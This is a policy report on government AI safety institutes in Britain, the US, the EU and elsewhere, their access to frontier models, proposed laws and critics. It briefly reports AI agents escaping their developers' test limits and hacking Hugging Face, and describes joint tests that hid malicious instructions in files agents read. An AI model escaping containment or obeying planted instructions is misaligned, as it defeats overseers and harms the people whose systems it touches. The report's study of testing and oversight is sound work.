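The December results on GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence that cooperation resumed, at least with OpenAI, because the testers had a version without the usual safeguards. The results do not show whether the institute had the model before its release. It is less certain that cooperation with Anthropic resumed. The institute's October study of Mythos 5 also covered newer Claude models, but the institute could have tested those after they went on sale.

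Testing a model after it goes on sale still has some value, because the institute can use it as any customer would and warn the government and the developer about what it finds. But British testers could not even buy Mythos 5.1, because the company offered it only to American organisations.

If every American developer stopped cooperating, the institute could still test models that anyone can download. But these lag several months behind closed models, so the government would not learn what the newest models can do until about the time criminals could download similar ones, which would be too late to prepare.

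### Britain's promised law

The Labour party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the King's Speech that July repeated the aim without naming a bill. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and put the institute at arm's length from ministers.

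Ministers' answers then grew vaguer. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use", and did not mention the institute (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In October a peer asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd described its research and gave the same answer about existing regulators (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

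That month an MP asked Narayan about making testing before release compulsory. He answered that the institute worked "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). In April 2026 another MP asked him about requiring independent assessments before companies develop systems with dangerous offensive abilities. Narayan said the institute's role was to build evidence for government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament.

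Regulation at the point of use suits a bank that scores loan applications with AI, because the financial regulator already supervises the bank. It works poorly for hacking, because no regulator supervises a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital, and the company that built the model is the one that could have prevented the attack. The ministers' formula covers "most" AI systems, which leaves open what should happen to the few that the manifesto was about.

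In September 2026 the Guardian reported that the plans for a frontier AI law had lapsed, although pressure for one was growing. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a private member's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor possible precursors. Such bills seldom pass without the government's support.

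Narayan said at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought the copyright claim overstated the law. Training on unlicensed material may lead copyright owners to sue, but it is unlikely to be a crime.

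Even if Narayan were right about copyright, his argument would not help the institute. His argument concerns models that companies might train in Britain, but most of the models the institute wants to test come from the United States. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in the English courts, it had to drop its training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. A law meant to secure access would have to apply to companies that sell or offer a model in Britain, wherever they built it.

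Others wanted the government to keep its promise. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that in 2024 the case for a law relied on hypothetical abilities, and that models such as Mythos have since made the danger real. Darren Jones, who had tried in 2018 to give the CDEI a basis in law, called in September 2026 for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence.

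The government also prefers an international solution, though it has not backed every proposal. Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reported that the UK had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory measures before release. In November Burnham made independent verification of AI development one of his principles for a G20 agreement, which he hopes to secure in 2027.

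On 7 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the BBC a more practical reason for holding back on legislation. He said that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, and that such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Britain is a much smaller market than the EU or the United States, so a company would lose less by launching there late or not at all. But Britain's testers were cut off in September even though the country had no such law. Even under an international agreement, each country would still have to legislate to give somebody the power to inspect.

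### The EU AI Office

The European Union passed the AI Act, which applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere. Its strictest rules require developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that frontier models pass.

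These duties began in August 2025. The European Commission, which acts through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, a month before the release of Mythos 5.1.

An inquiry can begin with a request for documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. The UK institute has no right to demand documents, information or access to a model.

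The Commission can then tell the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the office. When the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a formal alert, which can lead to an evaluation. The panel's members keep their other jobs, so they are more like the scientists who advised Britain's fertility regulator than the UK institute's full-time testers.

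In 2025 the Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125, a similar number to the institute's technical staff. But the office also supports European AI companies, promotes research and oversees other parts of the Act, and only one of its units specialises in the safety of the most advanced models. That year the Commission also issued a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with evaluations, including tests for biological and cyber risks. The office still needs its own people to judge the results and defend them against a company's lawyers.

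The first serious test of these powers concerns agents that escaped from their developers' test environments. Euronews reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this covers the escapes. If those lawyers are right, the EU's powers are weakest during development, when the UK institute now thinks risks are appearing.

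### What a British power would have changed

If Britain had copied the EU's law before September 2026, the law would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering the model to anyone in the UK. The EU's own powers have the same gap. A government can make inspection a condition of selling in its market, but it has little power over a model that a foreign company does not offer there.

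The law would have been more useful for the three models that went on sale on 22 September, because the institute could have demanded access to them without asking Washington. To test them before release, the institute would also have needed companies to be required to submit each model some weeks before launch, which the EU law does not do. Under that requirement, a company that had promised the White House to let American testers go first would have had to delay its British launch until both the Americans and the institute had finished.

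British customers would have disliked the delay, which is the drawback Reynolds has in mind. The benefit is that a refusal would have been public. Under the voluntary system, a company can sell a model in Britain, decline to have it tested there and say nothing, so Parliament depends on journalists to find out.

A British law would not protect the institute from an order like the one of 12 June. If London and Washington gave conflicting instructions, an American company would almost certainly obey Washington, which can stop it from exporting anything.

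### What powers might cost

Under the voluntary system, developers have discussed their safety methods with the institute's staff, partly because the institute finds faults they want to fix and cannot punish them for those faults.

If a finding could lead to a large fine, a company's engineers would have reason to clear each answer to the institute with lawyers, and to dispute a test's design before fixing the fault it exposed. The institute's staff would need to keep evidence that would hold up on appeal. Some researchers who took a pay cut to study frontier models would dislike spending their time on that, and they could easily find other work.

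These drawbacks are plausible, but nobody has measured them, since the EU's powers are only four months old. They also depend heavily on who imposes the penalties. Parliament could give the institute a right of access but leave a regulator or a court to decide whether a company has broken the law and what the penalty should be. The testers would then only report facts. Companies would still be wary of them, but less so than if the testers also imposed the fines.

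The lapse of the British plans may also make it harder for the institutes to get access. Araujo and colleagues thought the threat of stricter rules had probably helped them get it. That threat was credible while a bill was on its way, but companies have less reason to worry now that the business secretary has ruled one out.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute become less dependent on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, with its Inspect software as the common standard, and to research ways of verifying what AI developers and agents are doing. They think a country that is not an AI superpower is well placed to be an "honest broker". These projects would give the institute useful work during another freeze, and perhaps something the Americans want in exchange for access. But they would not show ministers what an unreleased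 model can do, and they could draw scarce technical staff away from testing, a danger Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge.

### Powers without testers

A right to inspect is of little use to officials who cannot tell whether an inspection has been thorough. A company could comply fully with an order for access by providing the model through an ordinary interface, with a token limit too low for long tasks. Testers who did not know how much the limit mattered would badly underestimate the model's capabilities in their report, even if they had used their legal power correctly.

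Skilled staff also know what to ask for. The institute's researchers could work out what happened in the July incident because they had the complete records on their own systems. The Commission's investigators will have to get the equivalent records from OpenAI and Anthropic, and know enough about how agents work to notice if something is missing.

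## Have other countries' AI safety institutes kept their expertise?

The United States has the only other national institute known to have tested frontier models before release. It has little money and no permanent director, but in July 2026 it could still assess a new Chinese model within weeks. Other governments have created institutes with similar names but much less access.

### Three names in three years

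The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, so they had little reason to fear working with it. According to EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly became the first director in February 2024, and the institute had an initial budget of $10 million that March.

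Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. News reports that month said NIST was preparing to dismiss many employees who were still on probation. The plan threatened the institute because it had only recently hired most of its staff. It is unclear how many people the institute lost.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the focus on testing and security, but its president, Brad Carson, said lawmakers still had to give the centre "sufficient resources and authority".

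President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", and by October 2026 the centre had taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre's mission has changed along with its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main government contact for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and represents American interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) listed five priorities for the centre, mostly about the adoption of American AI, its security, and competition with China, and none mentioned loss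 of human control.

A body that wants American AI to sell well abroad has a reason to play down the technology's faults. The UK government has a similar conflict of interest, but mostly uses different teams for promotion and testing.

### The Chinese models

The best public evidence of the centre's competence comes from its tests of Chinese models. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* is dated 8 July 2026, about three weeks after Z.ai released the model for anyone to download. The centre judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed the American models by about six months overall and four months in hacking.

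The hacking figure is consistent with the UK institute's estimate of four to seven months. The two institutes exchange ideas about methods, so their results aren't wholly independent, but their agreement is reassuring.

GLM-5.2 also seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting jailbreaks and hidden instructions meant to hijack it, though NIST (2026) cautioned about safeguards on models that anyone can download.

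Later in July the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their results a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot was due to make it downloadable. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks (CAISI, 2026). The leading American models achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 achieved it for none. No successes in 41 tries suggests a true rate below about 7%, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

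The institutes also used The Last Ones, the UK's 32-step simulated attack. Kimi K3 completed it in one of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The testers called the assessment preliminary because the access they had to Kimi K3 allowed only a few tests. Even so, officials learned before the download date that the model could sometimes attack a small, weakly defended network without help.

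### What the centre knows about American models

For the Kimi K3 comparison, the testers ran closed American models with their safeguards switched off. The public versions have safeguards on, so at least one of the two institutes had special access.

The US centre's formal access has grown since the first renaming. In 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI credited its work with NIST for insights into two new vulnerabilities. This is fairly good evidence that the testers were useful, because a developer has little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

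The public sees little of this work. For 2026, NIST lists assessments of three particular models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, all Chinese. American models appear in the reports mainly for comparison. To read a recent government evaluation of an American model, people have to go to the UK institute's website.

The reports on Chinese models have since stopped too. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre was no longer publishing its evaluations, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The centre still publishes guidance under its newest name, including advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its users. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

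The incident guidance suggests that staff still work on dangers close to loss of control, even though their official priorities do not mention it. But the guidance shows only that staff know how to run a test. Without published results, outsiders can't tell how many new models the centre is testing or how well.

### A centre without a director

In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has also been acting director of the centre since then.

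Lutnick had meanwhile invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) said in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to both men. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November ABC News reported, citing two former officials, that the government had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

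Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Supporters think working near the President could bring the centre more influence, and perhaps more money. The UK institute has benefited from being close to Downing Street, but it still publishes many of its results, including embarrassing ones, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if ministers interfere. The American centre had already stopped publishing evaluations when it moved closer to the White House.

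### What changed besides the name

The centre received $10 million in 2024 under its first name, and ABC News reports the same annual figure for 2026, so its known budget didn't fall with the renamings. But $10 million buys less than it did, because salaries have risen and a thorough test of a modern model needs far more computing. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing. The centre's staff numbers are unknown. The UK institute's budget is about eight times as large.

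The figure probably understates what the centre can draw on. It works with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies, some of which have large computers and secure facilities. It leads only unclassified evaluations of national security risks, so other agencies may be doing the most sensitive tests. The US government as a whole could therefore be better at judging a dangerous model than this small office.

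The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that no existing federal body has the necessary combination of flexibility, scale and technical depth. It proposes a new government-funded laboratory, sponsored by the Commerce Department. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

The centre has more access than it had in 2024, and its officials are closer to decision-makers. Its funding has stayed flat and its leadership has been unstable. The July assessments show that skilled testers were still there 13 months after the first renaming. Nothing published since then shows whether they stayed after Fall resigned.

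### The White House accord and the auditors

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes promises about internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

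Trump then put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of an AI task force. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, as DiMolfetta (2026) explained in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the companies in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company agreed to do:

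| Step | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Take on an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Bring minimum company standards for those controls into effect | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of the board check on compliance | End of January 2027 |

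None of these commitments requires a company to give the US centre a model or its auditor's findings. The centre's access still depends on its separate agreements and the government's secret framework for testing before release. As of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' commitments.

An auditor could check how a company behaves, which the centre mostly doesn't do. For example, if a company promises that two people must approve any change to the system that monitors its AI agents, an auditor with access to the records can find out whether two people approved each change. This would be valuable because several of the incidents of 2026 happened inside developers' own test systems. But the model could still be able to break into a power company even if every change was properly approved. Somebody has to test the model to discover that, and the commitment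 to hire an auditor does not require the auditor to do so.

The companies will also choose and pay their auditors. In financial auditing, the law sets standards for the accounts, and a regulator supervises the auditors. The accord's auditors will check companies partly against standards the companies write for themselves, with no fixed date for finishing the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is a good one, although her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if the government favoured accredited firms.

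The centre could help by telling auditors how to run a sound test, which is the kind of work NIST has always done. Its draft on uplift is a start. Checking whether auditors had followed the advice would take more staff, or at least someone with the authority to ask for the auditors' records.

### Eight other national bodies

Most other countries' institutes date from 2024 or later. Their current staff numbers and most of their budgets are unknown, though governments aren't necessarily keeping the figures secret.

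| Country | Body and host | Money | Known testing | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in a government IT agency | Unknown | Took part in joint tests; publishes guidance | None known |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University | Unknown | Runs its own tests and has led joint ones | None known |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, in a state electronics research institute | Unknown | Runs some of its own tests | None known |
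| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in the industry department | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 | Took part in joint tests | None known |
| France | INESIA, a network of existing public bodies | Unknown | Ran its own variation in a joint test | None known |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network under the government's AI programme | Unknown | None known | None known |
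| Australia | AI Safety Institute, in the industry department | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 | Australia joined a joint test before the institute opened | None known |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing organisations | Unknown | Some members run tests; the association mainly coordinates | Unknown |

Some of these bodies may have private arrangements with developers. But in April 2026, none of the eight had access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the year's most important models, for safety testing.

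*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries' research capacity with six criteria: a national institution or programme, dedicated funding, an official method of assessing risk, an official research report, published research by domestic organisations, and participation in international work. All six are worth having, but a government could meet them all without getting access to any new model before its release.

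### Singapore's testers and France's network

Singapore has no AI developer to rival OpenAI or Anthropic, but its institute designs tests, runs them on its own software, Moonshot, and teaches other countries how to mark the results. In 2026 it worked with South Korea on *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, which tested whether AI agents leak private information during 12 routine office tasks, such as setting up a new employee's accounts. The testers looked for five kinds of mistake, including failing to recognise a password as sensitive and sending information to the wrong audience.

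Unlike most of the UK's published tests, this one needed no attacker and no secret material. It concerned a danger that ordinary businesses already face, and both institutes could study it with models that anyone can use, so they learned to test agents without needing a developer's permission. That skill would carry over to a test for catastrophic risk, though the testers would also need specialists in biology or hacking and a much safer place to run the models.

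France chose a different structure. In early 2025 it set up INESIA, its institute for evaluating AI and keeping it secure, by linking public bodies that already worked on cybersecurity, computer science research and product testing, without creating a new legal entity. This was cheap and quick, and the experts would keep their jobs if a later government ended INESIA. But they work for organisations with other priorities. If a developer offered access to a model for five days, the network would first have to get several of those organisations to release the right people.

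UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises INESIA's advice to testers who are short of time, computing or experts. They should first ask what decision the work will inform and which results would change it, then run a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. This is sensible for a small team, but a light test could miss a danger that appears only in long runs, as the UK institute's experiments with token budgets showed.

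China's association also brings together existing organisations, some of which build AI models. These developers know the technology well and may see new models early, but they are poorly placed to judge their own work independently.

### The international network

Ten governments and institutions launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. India and China are not members.

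In December 2025 the institutes' network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the American institute had done six months earlier. The UK, which took over as coordinator, said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the change reflected the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. NIST described the network in more national terms, writing that the US centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

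The members have published three joint tests, the latest in July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes that test in full. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The main aim was to learn how to test agents, so the problems testers ran into mattered more than the scores.

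Singapore's part used 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were plainly harmful requests. Others had a malicious instruction hidden in a file the agent had to read. A third group looked harmless but contained a trap, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which included a password. The agents used simulated tools so they couldn't hurt anyone, but this made the tests less realistic. Two other AI models judged the results, and people who knew the languages checked the models' verdicts.

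The testers' definition of failure makes the scores hard to compare. In the third group, an agent failed if it leaked the password, refused a harmless task or couldn't work the tools. Suppose that in 100 English tasks an agent leaks the password 20 times and makes no other mistakes, so it passes 80%. In 100 Kiswahili tasks it leaks the password 10 times but mishandles the tools 30 times, so it passes 60%. The Kiswahili score is worse even though the agent leaked the password half as often. A table of pass rates wouldn't separate the two problems, but analysts can, because the people checking the results recorded the type of each failure.

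Singapore and South Korea designed their 2026 study to follow up an earlier finding that agents can struggle to handle sensitive data safely even when nobody is trying to trick them.

The members didn't share the work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the role of all ten members in the three tests and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from checking answers to writing new tasks about fraud, but there is no record of it running a model. A country can therefore contribute good work to a joint test without being able to repeat the test alone.

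The United States took no part in the network's third joint test, but the US centre hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025 and tested Kimi K3 with the UK seven months later. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is therefore too harsh when it concludes that the network has weakened since the Americans withdrew from joint testing, and calls its coordinating role "increasingly nominal". Still, in November 2026 Adan and colleagues counted only three published tests by the whole network, and pairs of institutes now do much of the joint testing.

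The network has turned to writing guidance. In February 2026 its members agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but the AI Security Institute said there was no settled way to do it. In July they completed their first guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which covers automated tests of language models. It explains how to choose a test, get a model's best performance, keep proper records and make results comparable. Its intended readers include private evaluators, so the auditors that American companies are about to hire could use it.

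### Which of them could assess a new frontier model alone?

Adan and colleagues say that independent evaluators need the freedom to choose their methods and publish their findings, the means to run and repeat tests, and continuity. To judge catastrophic risk, they also need early access to the model and a safe place to run it. By this standard, only the UK institute clearly qualifies today, and only when a developer cooperates.

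The US centre probably still has the skill to assess a new model's hacking abilities, and it has better access to American models than the UK has. But it shared its last published assessment with the UK, and on $10 million a year it would probably need help from other federal agencies to cover biological and chemical weapons. It may also be unable to publish what it finds.

The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers than either but has not yet shown that it can use them to carry out a full evaluation. Singapore and South Korea could run a competent test of a released model on subjects they know, such as data leaks. France might manage something broader if its member organisations lent enough people. There is no public evidence that Japan, Canada, India or Australia could test a new frontier model for severe risks without outside help. In May 2026, Australia agreed to exchange research findings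 and work on best practice with the UK's AI Security Institute. This should help the Australian institute's new staff learn, but the UK institute's summary of the agreement doesn't mention sharing access to models.

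## What do specialist safety institutes leave out?

The UK institute can assess a new frontier model better than most of its counterparts, partly because it concentrates on a few severe dangers. In February 2025 ministers narrowed its focus further, and critics accused them of neglecting harms that AI was already causing.

### The change of name

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

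Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with its 2023 founding plan, which listed biased outputs among the things to evaluate. In the same plan, the UK government wrote that it needed "sociotechnical" expertise, or knowledge of how technology and society affect each other. But the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, and most of its published tests are consistent with that. The announcement probably ended more planned work on bias than existing work.

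Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, to explain where the dropped subjects would go. His department would deal with bias through a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance. The CDEI had started the assurance work, and Kyle's department had broken up the CDEI's successor a month before the letter.

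Michael Birtwistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, was "deeply concerned" that the AI Security Institute's new remit excluded bias. Quoted in Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he accepted that the government should act on crime and national security, but asked who would now study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. Kyle had told Onwurah that the change matched what the public expected of the institute. Birtwistle thought it did not, and neither cited a survey. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "downgrade", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a 'downgrade' of ethics standards* (2025).

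Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at AI Now, an American institute that studies the social effects of AI, feared instead that the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory would lead to superficial tests that cleared unreliable models for military use. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships. The press release announcing the UK institute's new name also announced a government agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Restoring bias to the institute's remit would not answer Khlaaf's objection, because she doubted that the institute would handle security properly.

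In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee complained that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high‑stakes AI safety", in a passage quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the minister Viscount Camrose had acknowledged a shift in emphasis towards safety.

The peers wanted a different balance, with more attention to near-term risks such as discrimination and to commercial opportunities. They thought a catastrophe unlikely within three years but would not rule one out. They also recommended mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, which is further than ministers have gone since.

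### Workers, claimants and minorities

The critics mainly argue that no one in government still has the job of studying how AI harms ordinary people. LBC reports that they pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia and the Netherlands. In the best-known Dutch case, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and one of its risk-scoring systems used nationality as a factor.

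*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes similar dangers in Britain, none of which requires a frontier model. Its examples are software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people.

Ministers reply that existing law covers such harms. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that data protection and equality law apply to AI just as they apply to older statistical methods (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). An employer who uses software to discriminate still breaks equality law.

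Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, pointed out that the Human Rights Act binds only public authorities and asked which regulators could block a dangerous system before anyone used it. Narayan's main example was a 2025 law that sets conditions for automated decisions. Otherwise, regulators mostly check compliance after release, and he presented the AI Security Institute's pre-release tests as the complement to those checks. But the institute had stopped focusing on bias a year earlier, so its tests would be little help to the prisoners and workers the committee was worried about.

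The government has closed at least one gap in the law. Narayan admitted to the committee that some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act. According to Parallel Parliament, by May 2026 ministers had taken powers to regulate them under the Crime and Policing Act. Dealing with one harm at a time can work when people notice the harm and Parliament acts quickly.

But many people will not notice. A worker facing a disciplinary hearing may not know that software picked them out, and so would have no reason to complain to a regulator. The human rights committee found that no single body coordinates the regulators, and that developers can pass legal liability to the organisations that buy their systems. Regulators are also short of money for this work. In February 2024 the government promised £10 million to prepare them all for AI, less than a sixth of what the UK institute now receives every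 year.

The public sector also has trouble measuring these harms. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that the government still lacks ways to tell whether its oversight of AI in public services works (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). In a letter to Narayan, the Royal Statistical Society warned that regulation had developed faster than the ability to evaluate AI. Somebody with technical training has to count the errors, so better deliberation would not fix this.

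The institute's defenders can also point to its research on how models persuade people and how well society could withstand AI's effects. That research is more useful to voters and chatbot users than to a claimant who lost payments because of a simple scoring program.

In September 2026 the minister Andrew Western told an MP that the government had created an AI Economics Institute to help it respond to shocks in the labour market (Khan and Western (2026), in *Employment*). Ministers had again set up a specialist body to fill a gap.

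The human rights committee wants an AI bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) proposed that the UK institute work with existing regulators to test AI products where people use them, such as in a government office, and that the institute and the regulators both have the power to block unsafe products. These critics' proposals are closer to the HFEA, the fertility regulator, than to the CDEI. They would be expensive, since the Ada Lovelace Institute put the usual cost of an established safety regulator at more than £100 million a year.

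### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The critics also object that technical experts are making moral choices for everyone. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, base their argument on the work of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure a risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide whether the public should bear it.

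Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of taking over that decision. They argue that these groups use a supposed arms race with China, and speculative threats to humanity's existence, to justify looser safety standards for military AI. Some of those threats now look less speculative, because a year after the paper was published in April 2025, a model completed the UK institute's simulated attack on a corporate network for the first time, but their argument about who should decide does not depend on how large the danger is.

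On paper, the UK institute follows Starr's rule, since it neither declares models safe nor decides on releases. But the government has not taken on those decisions either. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, the first being the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. The MPs concluded that the government should make such decisions and answer to Parliament for them. Until it does, each developer decides for itself how much risk to impose on the public.

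Testers still have more influence than their formal role suggests. The institute is helping to write standards for developing advanced AI securely, and setting a required level of protection means accepting the risk that remains. If ministers adopt the standard without discussing that risk, the testers will have decided for them how much risk to accept.

The public has had little part in this so far. Narayan told the human rights committee that the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park was a "very insular, elite conversation" among about 250 people. He preferred the 2026 summit in India, which he said had 250,000 attendees. But a government cannot learn from high attendance how much risk its citizens would accept.

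Ethics bodies do consult the public. The Warnock committee took submissions, and the HFEA surveyed opinion on mitochondrial donation. The effect of these consultations is harder to show. The HFEA found general support for the treatment and Parliament then allowed it, but MPs might have voted the same way without the survey. Public anxiety helped persuade the Warnock committee to set a precise limit on embryo research, but doctors and a biologist supplied the arguments for setting it at 14 days.

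None of these exercises clearly reversed a decision. They may be more useful as warnings. Ofqual had no such warning in 2020, when it misjudged what students would accept. The AI Security Institute could commission similar surveys and workshops without becoming an ethics body.

### Answering to companies and to Parliament

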